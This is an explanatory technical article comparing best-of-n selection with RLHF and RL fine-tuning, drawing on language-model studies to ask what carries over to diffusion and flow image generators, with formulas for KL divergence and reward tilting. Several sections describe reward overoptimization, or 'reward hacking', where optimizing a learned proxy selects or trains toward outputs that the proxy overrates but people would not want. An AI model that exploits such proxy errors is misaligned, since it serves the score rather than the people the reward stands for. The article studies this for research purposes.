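# Best-of-n and RLHF in language models as evidence about image generation

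## How image generators sample and how a reward can be raised

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to improve the outputs of a generative model, an AI system that writes text or makes pictures on request. Both need a reward, a number that rates an output. In best-of-n, the user generates n outputs from one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the model unchanged. RLHF trains the model further, on a reward learned from people's preferences, until a single output tends to get a high reward. The best-known comparisons of the two methods used language models. Makers of image generators now use both methods too, but image generators produce outputs differently, so results about text may not hold for pictures.

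### From noise to picture

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the usual reinforcement learning (RL) methods for text depend on this product.

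Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. They start from an array of random numbers, the starting noise, and remove the noise in small steps until the array describes a picture. To save computation, the array is usually a latent, a much smaller array of continuous numbers than the picture itself, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into pixels at the end. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the openly available flow model behind many recent experiments, latents are one eighth the width and height of the picture, according to *SFA* (2026), a paper on faster image generation. A 512 by 512 pixel picture thus corresponds to a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each holding several numbers.

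In a flow model, training takes the latent of a real picture, $x_0$, and an array of pure noise, $x_1$, and mixes them in some proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from picture to noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, takes a small step against the predicted direction, runs the network again at the new point, and repeats until it reaches $t=0$.

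*Keystone* (2026), a study of search methods for diffusion models, uses 40 of these denoising steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and for three other generators. A step normally costs one pass of the network. Many samplers also use guidance, which means that they run the network once with the prompt and once without it and exaggerate the difference; this ties the picture more closely to the prompt and costs a second pass. Researchers therefore count sampling compute in function evaluations, that is, in network passes. (Forty steps is not a law of nature. *MeanFlowAdvantage* (2026) trains a version of the same Stable Diffusion model that draws a picture in four.)

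With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. A seed, the integer that initialises the random number generator, fixes that noise, so the same seed and prompt give the same picture. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compared best-of-n with RL training on the same generator, Bhatnagar (2026) regenerated 128 pictures on another graphics card of the same type, and all 128 matched the originals in every pixel.

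A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the next latent is a draw from a bell curve in many dimensions. The network computes the curve's centre, and the designer sets its width. From the same seed, a stochastic and a deterministic sampler give different pictures, but over many pictures the choice of sampler should make almost no difference. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stochastic version of the flow sampler that keeps the same distribution of latents at every noise level, apart from the error caused by taking steps of finite size.

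Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that training on a reward can make a language model's sampling more random but cannot widen the noise in a flow model. A language model's network computes the probability of each token, so training can spread probability over more tokens wherever that raises the reward. A flow model's network moves only the centre of the bell curve, although training can still change how varied the finished pictures look.

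Some image generators, such as Emu3 and Janus-Pro, produce a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence. Liu and colleagues list both among the autoregressive models.

### Learned rewards and rules

A learned reward is a network that predicts which pictures people will like. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started from real users' prompts with four to nine pictures each and had annotators rank the pictures, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts. On these they trained a scorer, also named ImageReward. If $f(T,x)$ is the score of picture $x$ for prompt $T$, training pushes up

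$$\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the picture that the annotators ranked higher and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point then stands for a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the picture.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected the comparisons for PickScore from users of a web application, who wrote their own prompts and clicked on the better of two pictures. PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. Human experts who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8% because ties earn part credit, so even a good score is not far above chance. Kirstain and colleagues also found that PickScore at times favours the more attractive picture over the more faithful one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,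 a textbook on training language models, treats such errors as normal for the method, since a learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and training that pushes too hard on it goes wrong.

A rule-based reward checks whether an image meets a stated condition. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark that fills templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" with common objects and tests six things: one object, two objects, a count, a colour, a relative position, and two objects in two colours. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. To check position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them, so that overlapping objects do not count as left and right of each other. To check colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and passes the result to a classifier. The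 picture scores 1 if every element is right and 0 otherwise. This score agreed with human annotators in 83% of cases, while the annotators agreed with one another in 88%.

Text in pictures allows a similar check. Liu and colleagues score the lettering in a picture as $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-letter edits needed to match the text requested in the prompt and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is that text's length. A sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN scores 0.75.

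Strictly speaking, RLHF is only training on a reward learned from preferences, while "RL fine-tuning" also includes training on rule-based rewards. The distinction matters for image generation because several of the most-studied image models were trained on GenEval's rules rather than preferences.

### One prompt, two methods

Bhatnagar's test set contains the prompt "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The base model, the generator before any fine-tuning on a reward, is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

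Best-of-16 on this prompt means generating sixteen pictures, each from a different seed, and keeping the one that a selector scores highest. Bhatnagar's selector is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question as input. The question is whether the figure shows the prompt, and the score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes". A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the chosen picture is correct. A careful experiment keeps the judge separate from the selector, since a judge with the same blind spots will accept the selector's mistakes.

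How good could any selector be? A perfect selector finds a correct picture whenever there is one among the n. Nobody can deploy such a thing, but its success rate is a useful ceiling, and its name is pass@n. If a single picture is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, 16 pictures give a 15% chance of at least one success, and 128 pictures give a 72% chance. In practice, researchers do not know $p$, so they draw $N$ pictures, count the $m$ correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of $n$ pictures from those $N$ that contain at least one correct picture. This share is $1-\binom{N-m}{n}/\binom{N}{n}$. For example, if 2 of 32 pictures are correct, the estimated pass@8 is 44%.

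The base model produced no confirmed correct picture of the laptop and the pizza in 1,024 tries, so even a perfect selector would have had none to choose. This prompt is one of ten such extreme cases among 398, and the automatic judges may have missed a good picture. Still, the fine-tuned model that Bhatnagar tested does draw the scene.

RL fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. Suppose the laptop prompt were one of the training prompts. The current model draws a group of pictures for it (24 in the released models that Zhang and Liu describe), and the reward scores each one. In training, the GenEval reward gives partial credit, for example to a picture with one laptop and one pizza in the wrong places. Suppose four pictures score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so they are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 standard deviations from the mean. The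 update makes the steps that led to the first picture more probable and the steps that led to the last one less probable. If all the pictures in a group score the same, their scores give no information about which steps to make more or less probable.

The laptop prompt was not in the training set, but the model had trained on other prompts from the same family of templates, and what it learned there carried over. Best-of-n carries nothing over between prompts and has to generate n pictures for each one. RL fine-tuning needs a lot of computing resources, but only once, during training. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) note in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* that the standard algorithm holds three models in memory at once: the generator in training, a reference copy and the reward model.

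The update needs the probability of what the model did, but as Xu and colleagues observed, a diffusion model does not give this probability for a finished picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) both work around this by treating each denoising step as an action. The model produces the next latent from the prompt, the step number and the current latent, and the reward arrives only with the final picture. A stochastic sampler draws each next latent from a bell curve of known centre and width, so the probability of each action has an exact formula, and training can raise or lower it. Black's group called its method DDPO and tested it on several rewards, including the file size of the picture. DPOK used ImageReward and added a penalty for moving away from the base model. This approach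 was applied to flow models later, because their samplers are deterministic and leave no choice between actions. Liu and colleagues supplied a stochastic sampler for them. Their method, Flow-GRPO, trains with 10 denoising steps to save time and generates with 40. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, and its public checkpoints are the main fine-tuned models in the experiments of both Bhatnagar and Zhang and Liu.

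### Distance from the base model

The penalty in DPOK and Flow-GRPO is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probability distribution is from the base model's. Each output has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the fine-tuned model's outputs, measured in nats.

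Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose that the base model gets a prompt right in 10% of its pictures and the fine-tuned model in 80%, and ignore every other difference between them. Then

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36 \text{ nats}$$

Two identical models would give 0, and a fine-tuned model that succeeds half the time would give 0.51. The divergence is larger when the base model rarely succeeds. Reaching 80% gives about 6.9 nats if the base rate is one in ten thousand, and the divergence is infinite if the base rate is exactly zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Treating the 10% model as the fine-tuned one in the first example gives 1.15.

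Penalising distance from the base model makes it harder for a generator to earn a high reward with pictures that nobody would want. Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward with and without this penalty, and both models reached 95%. An automatic rating of picture quality fell from the base model's 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of at most about the logarithm of n. For image models, this is harder to compare with the shift from training, because the KL divergence between distributions of finished pictures has no closed form. Fan and colleagues therefore penalised an upper bound on it.

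With the same base model and reward, a developer can use compute either to generate more outputs and select the best or to train new weights. If selection does as well as RLHF for text, what does that imply for images?

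## What language-model studies found about best-of-n and RLHF

In a 2021 OpenAI paper, people preferred answers from best-of-n to answers from RLHF by a clear margin. A 2022 OpenAI paper mostly compared how far each method moves a model from its starting point for a given improvement, which is easy to mistake for comparing how good their answers are. These two papers are the main source of the idea that best-of-n does about as well as RLHF for text, though neither found quite that.

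### Which answers people preferred

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links and save quotations before writing a paragraph-length answer with references. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

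GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without further training, so it was first trained to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. The resulting model is the base model for this comparison. People then judged pairs of model-written answers, and a reward model was trained on about 16,000 of these judgments. As with ImageReward, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

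The team used both RL and best-of-n to raise this one reward. For RL, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for language models at the time, with a penalty at every token for moving away from the imitation-trained model. For best-of-n, they drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

With the largest model (175 billion parameters), human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to the imitation-trained model's answer 68% of the time, and they preferred the RL model's answer to the imitation-trained model's answer 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, these percentages correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 gained a little more than twice as much as RL. If preferences follow that scale, people would choose the best-of-64 answer over the RL answer about 61% of the time, though this figure is calculated rather than measured.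 Best-of-64 also has to generate 64 answers to each question, while the RL model generates one.

Combining the methods, by drawing the n answers from the RL model, gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because both methods optimize against the same reward model, whose errors are easy to exploit, and because RL makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. They left RL out of their final system, although they found it somewhat useful when less compute is available for each answer.

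Why did selection win? The paper offers four possible reasons and tests none of them:

- Best-of-n uses more compute per question, and many attempts may simply help.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the selector judges what it found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for those answers than for the RL model's.
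- RL needs its settings tuned, and best-of-n does not.

The second reason has no obvious counterpart in image generation, because an image generator does not look anything up. The third and fourth could apply to any generator, and they concern how well this RL run went rather than what RL can do.

The measured gain from RL also depended heavily on how well the baseline was tuned. Nakano and colleagues tuned the number of passes over the demonstrations and the randomness of sampling for the imitation-trained model, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the RL model.

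### How far each method moves the model

Human comparisons are too expensive for the thousands of measurements that a curve needs, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. A small model's score is the proxy reward, which best-of-n or RL optimizes. The gold model's score for the same answers shows whether they improved by the standard the proxy was meant to match.

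At first, the proxy and gold rewards rise together. With more optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward levels off and then falls. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). The gold model can also be wrong. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

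Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the base model's gold scores. Each method has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For both methods, $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy model gets larger.

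The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and gets back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so it comes down more slowly. (Very close to the base model the RL formula must be wrong, since its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this defect, but those fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.)

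With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion answers. Nobody draws that many, so in practice best-of-n cannot move very far from the base model. RL doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended.

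The best-of-n formula also predicted new data well. The team chose it after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that RL had to move much further from the base model than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence, to make the same gains in gold reward. RL also moved further before the gold reward began to fall. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. RL needed more proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

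The paper does not show that best-of-n gives better answers than RL, and its results on peak gold reward slightly favor RL. Later accounts of the paper leave this out. For example, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, cite the paper as one of two sources for the statement that best-of-n often matches RLHF.

Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model got more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings. Their result need not conflict with the image experiment in which Liu and colleagues' KL penalty preserved picture quality, since that experiment compared two models at equal reward, not equal KL divergence.

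Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, switching from British to American spelling would raise its KL divergence from the base model but might not change the reward at all. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot with little KL divergence.

A more recent paper compares the methods by KL divergence anyway, but with a better reference point. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. The distribution that reaches it is the tilted distribution, which reweights each of the base model's outputs by the exponential of its reward divided by $\lambda$, the weight of the KL penalty. They prove that its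 gain in reward is exactly

$$\lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{tilted}\,\|\,\text{base}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tilted})\big]$$

In the earlier example, the base model is right 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. If the fine-tuned model is the tilted distribution, the two divergences are 1.36 and 1.15 nats, and the $\lambda$ that produces this tilt is 0.28. Multiplying their sum, 2.51, by $\lambda$ gives 0.70, the gain from 10% to 80%. Earlier theory gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Researchers can also estimate the new limit before any training, from a few thousand of the base model's answers to each prompt.

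Monteiro Paes and colleagues then tested real methods against this limit on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful requests safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every $n$ up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO (the group-scoring algorithm that Flow-GRPO adapts to images) stayed well below it, even though the team searched many settings and reported the best run.

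Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a structural limitation in current RL methods. Two tasks and two fairly small models are weak evidence for that, but the experiment does confirm Gao and colleagues' result about KL divergence with a newer algorithm. However, it has no gold reward. The vertical axis shows the same score that each method was optimizing, so the experiment cannot show which answers people would prefer. RL can also still reach a high reward despite using KL divergence inefficiently, if the developer allows enough divergence.

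### What goes wrong as n grows

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to unusual outputs, where the proxy's rules of thumb stop working. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise followed bell curves of equal width, each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of gold reward on average, however far selection went.

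Best-of-n selects for exactly these outputs. Khalaf and colleagues describe it by ranking all the base model's possible answers from lowest to highest proxy reward. On average, the selected answer falls at the fraction $n/(n+1)$ of this ranking, which for best-of-64 is between the 98th and 99th percentiles. If the selector is reliable for the bottom 95% of answers and misleading for the top 5%, a random answer falls in the misleading part 5% of the time, while the selected answer falls there 40% of the time with best-of-10 and 96% with best-of-64.

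Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best $n$, which a developer can find from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. They tested this using small reward models trained on partly wrong labels as proxies and a larger reward model as the trusted scorer, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where the true reward collapsed at large $n$, tuning $n$ avoided the collapse.

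Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much is lost even at the best $n$. They compare best-of-n with some good model that one would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here $C$ measures how rare the good model's answers are under the base model, and $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the reward model on the base model's answers. As $n$ grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, but the second term rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. A hundred times as many candidates makes the second term ten times as large.

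At the best compromise, the shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. When the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is about 0.046. Best-of-n can't improve on this rate in general, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it does no better. But best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves nearly the best possible rate if no answer is far rarer under the base model than under the good one.

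In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of best-of-n depended heavily on the reward model. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Compared with taking the first answer, selecting with the largest of four reward models raised accuracy by 13%, while selecting with the smallest lowered it by almost 6%. Their more cautious selection rule, designed to keep misleadingly high scores from dominating, removed that loss. In many of the other comparisons, the difference between their rule and plain best-of-n was within the margin of error.

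Block has since defended best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that the negative result depends on what one measures. Huang and colleagues measured average true reward and assumed that the reward model's numerical error is small. But reward models learn from pairs of answers, and evaluations usually count wins. If one measures how often the selected answer beats another answer, and assumes that the reward model seldom misranks a pair, best-of-n with a well-tuned $n$ is optimal.

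The studies agree that too large an $n$ can do harm, including Sriraman and Block's, which proposes a variant that prevents it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as $n$ grew, but kept improving under another cautious rule.

Some selectors pass or fail each answer separately instead of ranking them, as unit tests do with programs. A developer can then draw answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that the accuracy of this method has a ceiling, however much compute is used. Suppose that on some task 10% of a model's programs are correct and pass, 5% are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. Drawing until one passes gives a correct program two times out of three, and allowing more draws doesn't improve this. A stronger model that is right 70% of the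 time on its first try will always be more accurate on that task.

They measured this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used each task's original short list of tests to select a program and a much longer list to check whether it was correct. Among programs that passed the short list, those from weaker models failed the long one more often. Many of these models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison, even with unlimited draws.

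If wrong answers do harm, it is better to stop after a few attempts. Assuming that a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. This is because the easy tasks are solved within a few draws, and a program that passes on the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong. The experiments cover only programming, and the rate of false passes rose much more slowly for some model families, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

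### What could be tested on images

The language-model studies support five claims that are specific enough to test on an image generator.

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| With the same reward model, people's preference rises more from best-of-64 than from RL | Nakano and colleagues | One system with web access; 64 answers drawn against one |
| Best-of-n reaches a given reward at a lower KL divergence than RL | Gao and colleagues; Monteiro Paes and colleagues | PPO and GRPO; RL's KL divergence computed from token probabilities |
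| At equal proxy reward, the two methods reach roughly similar gold reward | Gao and colleagues | A reward model in place of people; mostly no KL penalty |
| Beyond some n, more candidates can make the selected answer worse | Gao and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Khalaf and colleagues | A learned reward with errors among its highest scores |
| With a pass/fail selector, false passes cap accuracy | Stroebl and colleagues | Measured on code only, though the argument is general |

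The reward in each of the first three rows was learned. A rule-based reward such as GenEval's fails in different ways from a network that predicts preferences. Some of GenEval's disagreements with human annotators are presumably cases where it passes an image that they would fail. If so, the ceiling in the last row applies to best-of-n with GenEval as the selector.

These comparisons also assume that the user receives one answer, which suits a chatbot, but image services often show several pictures and let the user choose. The user is then a second selector, so the variety that RL removes may matter more than it did in *WebGPT*. None of the comparisons weighs the compute used for training against the compute used to draw extra answers, so they don't show which method uses less compute overall.

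The claim about KL divergence is the hardest to apply to images, because a diffusion model does not give the probability of a finished picture. The relation between proxy and gold reward is much easier to check, since it only requires two scorers to rate the same set of pictures.

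## The case that the finding carries over to images

Best-of-n and KL-penalised training both reweight the base model's distribution, so that high-reward outputs become more common and low-reward outputs become rarer. An exact formula gives the new weight of each output for best-of-n, and another does so for the best result that KL-penalised training could reach. Both formulas use rewards and the base model's probabilities, and neither requires the outputs to be made of tokens. If these formulas explain why best-of-n did so well for text, it should also do well for images.

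### What best-of-n does to the base model

For a given prompt, let $F(x)$ be the rank of output $x$, meaning the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than $x$. A picture with rank 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the pictures for that prompt. If no two outputs have the same reward, the ranks of random outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward measures. For example, a tenth of the outputs have a rank below one tenth.

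Best-of-n draws $n$ such ranks and keeps the highest. The highest is below some value $u$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $u^n$. The slope of $u^n$ is $n u^{n-1}$, and this is the density of the selected rank, compared with a density of 1 for a single random draw. If $p(x)$ is the base model's density, the selected output therefore has the density

$$p_n(x) = n\,F(x)^{n-1}\,p(x)$$

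which is also how Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it for language models. With $n=4$, a picture of median rank becomes half as likely as before ($4 \times 0.5^3$), and the very best picture becomes four times as likely. No output can gain more than a factor of $n$.

The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln F(x)$, and the average of $\ln F$ over selected outputs is

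$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\ln u \; du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

so that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. Each doubling of $n$ adds a little less than 0.7 nats.

The result depends only on $n$, so it can be applied to images by counting the draws, without knowing the probability of a finished picture.

### Ties

Gao and colleagues, like most people who worked on text, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for language models. A language model has a finite set of possible answers, so it can draw the same one twice, and a repeated answer adds no new option to select from. The exact probability of selecting answer $x$ is $F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$, where $F^-(x)$ is the share of outputs that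 score strictly lower than $x$.

The simplest example from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always found the better one, it would be only $\ln 2$ (0.69) nats from the base model. The formula exceeds that value at $n=5$ and grows without limit. A real prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" is somewhat similar because it has few likely answers, and Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high for it at around 20 draws. For long answers the error is tiny. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so at $n=16$ it stays below 0.01 nats as long as no answer is more likely than 1 in 48,000.

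The mistake made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is in plots of reward against KL divergence, so correcting it strengthens the older results in favour of best-of-n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to outputs that do not come from a finite list, and Beirami and colleagues name diffusion models as a case that this extension covers. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact if each output has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously. Because a continuous latent almost never repeats, the formula should fit an image generator with a learned reward such as PickScore better than it fits a language model.

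A rule-based reward brings the ties back, however continuous the latents are. If GenEval's score is simply pass or fail, all passing pictures tie for first place, and best-of-n picks among them at random. The mix of pictures within the passing group stays as it was, and likewise within the failing group, so the divergence depends only on the two pass rates. Suppose that the base model passes 25% of the time. With four draws the pass rate rises to $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%, and the divergence is

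$$0.684\,\ln\frac{0.684}{0.25} + 0.316\,\ln\frac{0.316}{0.75} \approx 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

which is about two thirds of what the formula gives.

| n | KL, no ties | Chance of beating a random base output, no ties | Pass rate, from a base rate of 25% | KL, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 68% | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 99% | 1.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | nearly 100% | 1.39 |

The last column levels off at $\ln 4$ because further draws change nothing once every selected picture passes. Anyone who compares a fine-tuned image model with best-of-64 on GenEval and takes best-of-64 to be 3.17 nats from the base model would overstate that distance by more than a factor of two on such a prompt.

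The middle column is the win rate, the chance that the selected output scores higher than a fresh output from the base model. The $n$ candidates and the fresh output all come from the base model, so without ties each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to score highest. The win rate is therefore $n/(n+1)$, the chance that the highest score belongs to one of the $n$ candidates.

### What KL-penalised training aims at

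RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $q$ with the highest average reward minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the base model. Write $Z$ for the average of $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$ over the base model's outputs, where $r$ is the reward. In symbols, the tilted distribution is then

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

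Training cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when $q$ equals $q^*$ and negative otherwise, since a KL divergence is never below zero. So the tilted distribution is the only optimum. The argument is the same for text and images, except that the averages are sums over possible answers for text and integrals over latents for images.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the matching result for a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty. They also show that if a method stays within the budget and its average reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, it lies within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ nats of the tilted distribution. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.28$, a method whose pass rate is 0.01 below the optimum can be at most 0.04 nats away. The bound holds whether the method selects outputs or trains weights,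 so near-optimal methods of both kinds produce almost the same distribution.

With a pass/fail reward the tilt becomes very simple. Every passing output gets the same extra factor, $e^{1/\lambda}$, so the odds of a pass rise by that factor too. If the base model passes with probability $s$ and the tilted distribution with probability $s'$, then

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

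The penalty weight $\lambda$ is fixed for the whole training run, so the ideal result of training adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prompt, easy or hard. In Bhatnagar's image data, however, the shift varied widely between prompts.

With $\lambda = 0.28$, the odds rise by a factor of 36. The table shows how that would change the results for four prompts, and how many base-model pictures a perfect selector would need to do at least as well.

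| Base pass rate | Pass rate after the tilt | Base-model pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 6 |
| 10% | 80% | 16 |
| 1% | 27% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 0.36% | 36 |

The last column never goes above 36 because, when the tilt raises the odds by a whole-number factor, a perfect selector with that many draws does at least as well for any base rate. The table also shows that an ideal tilt does little for prompts that the base model almost never gets right. If training took an image generator from 0.01% to 80% success on some prompts, while the odds of success on easier prompts rose by a factor of 36, the trained model would not be a tilted version of its base model.

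### How close the two distributions are

Both formulas multiply the base density by a factor that rises with the reward. This factor depends on the reward's size in training and on its rank in best-of-n. If a developer doubles every score of a learned reward, best-of-n picks the same pictures as before, but the ideal result of training changes as if $\lambda$ had been halved. This is one reason Sriraman and Block count misranked pairs.

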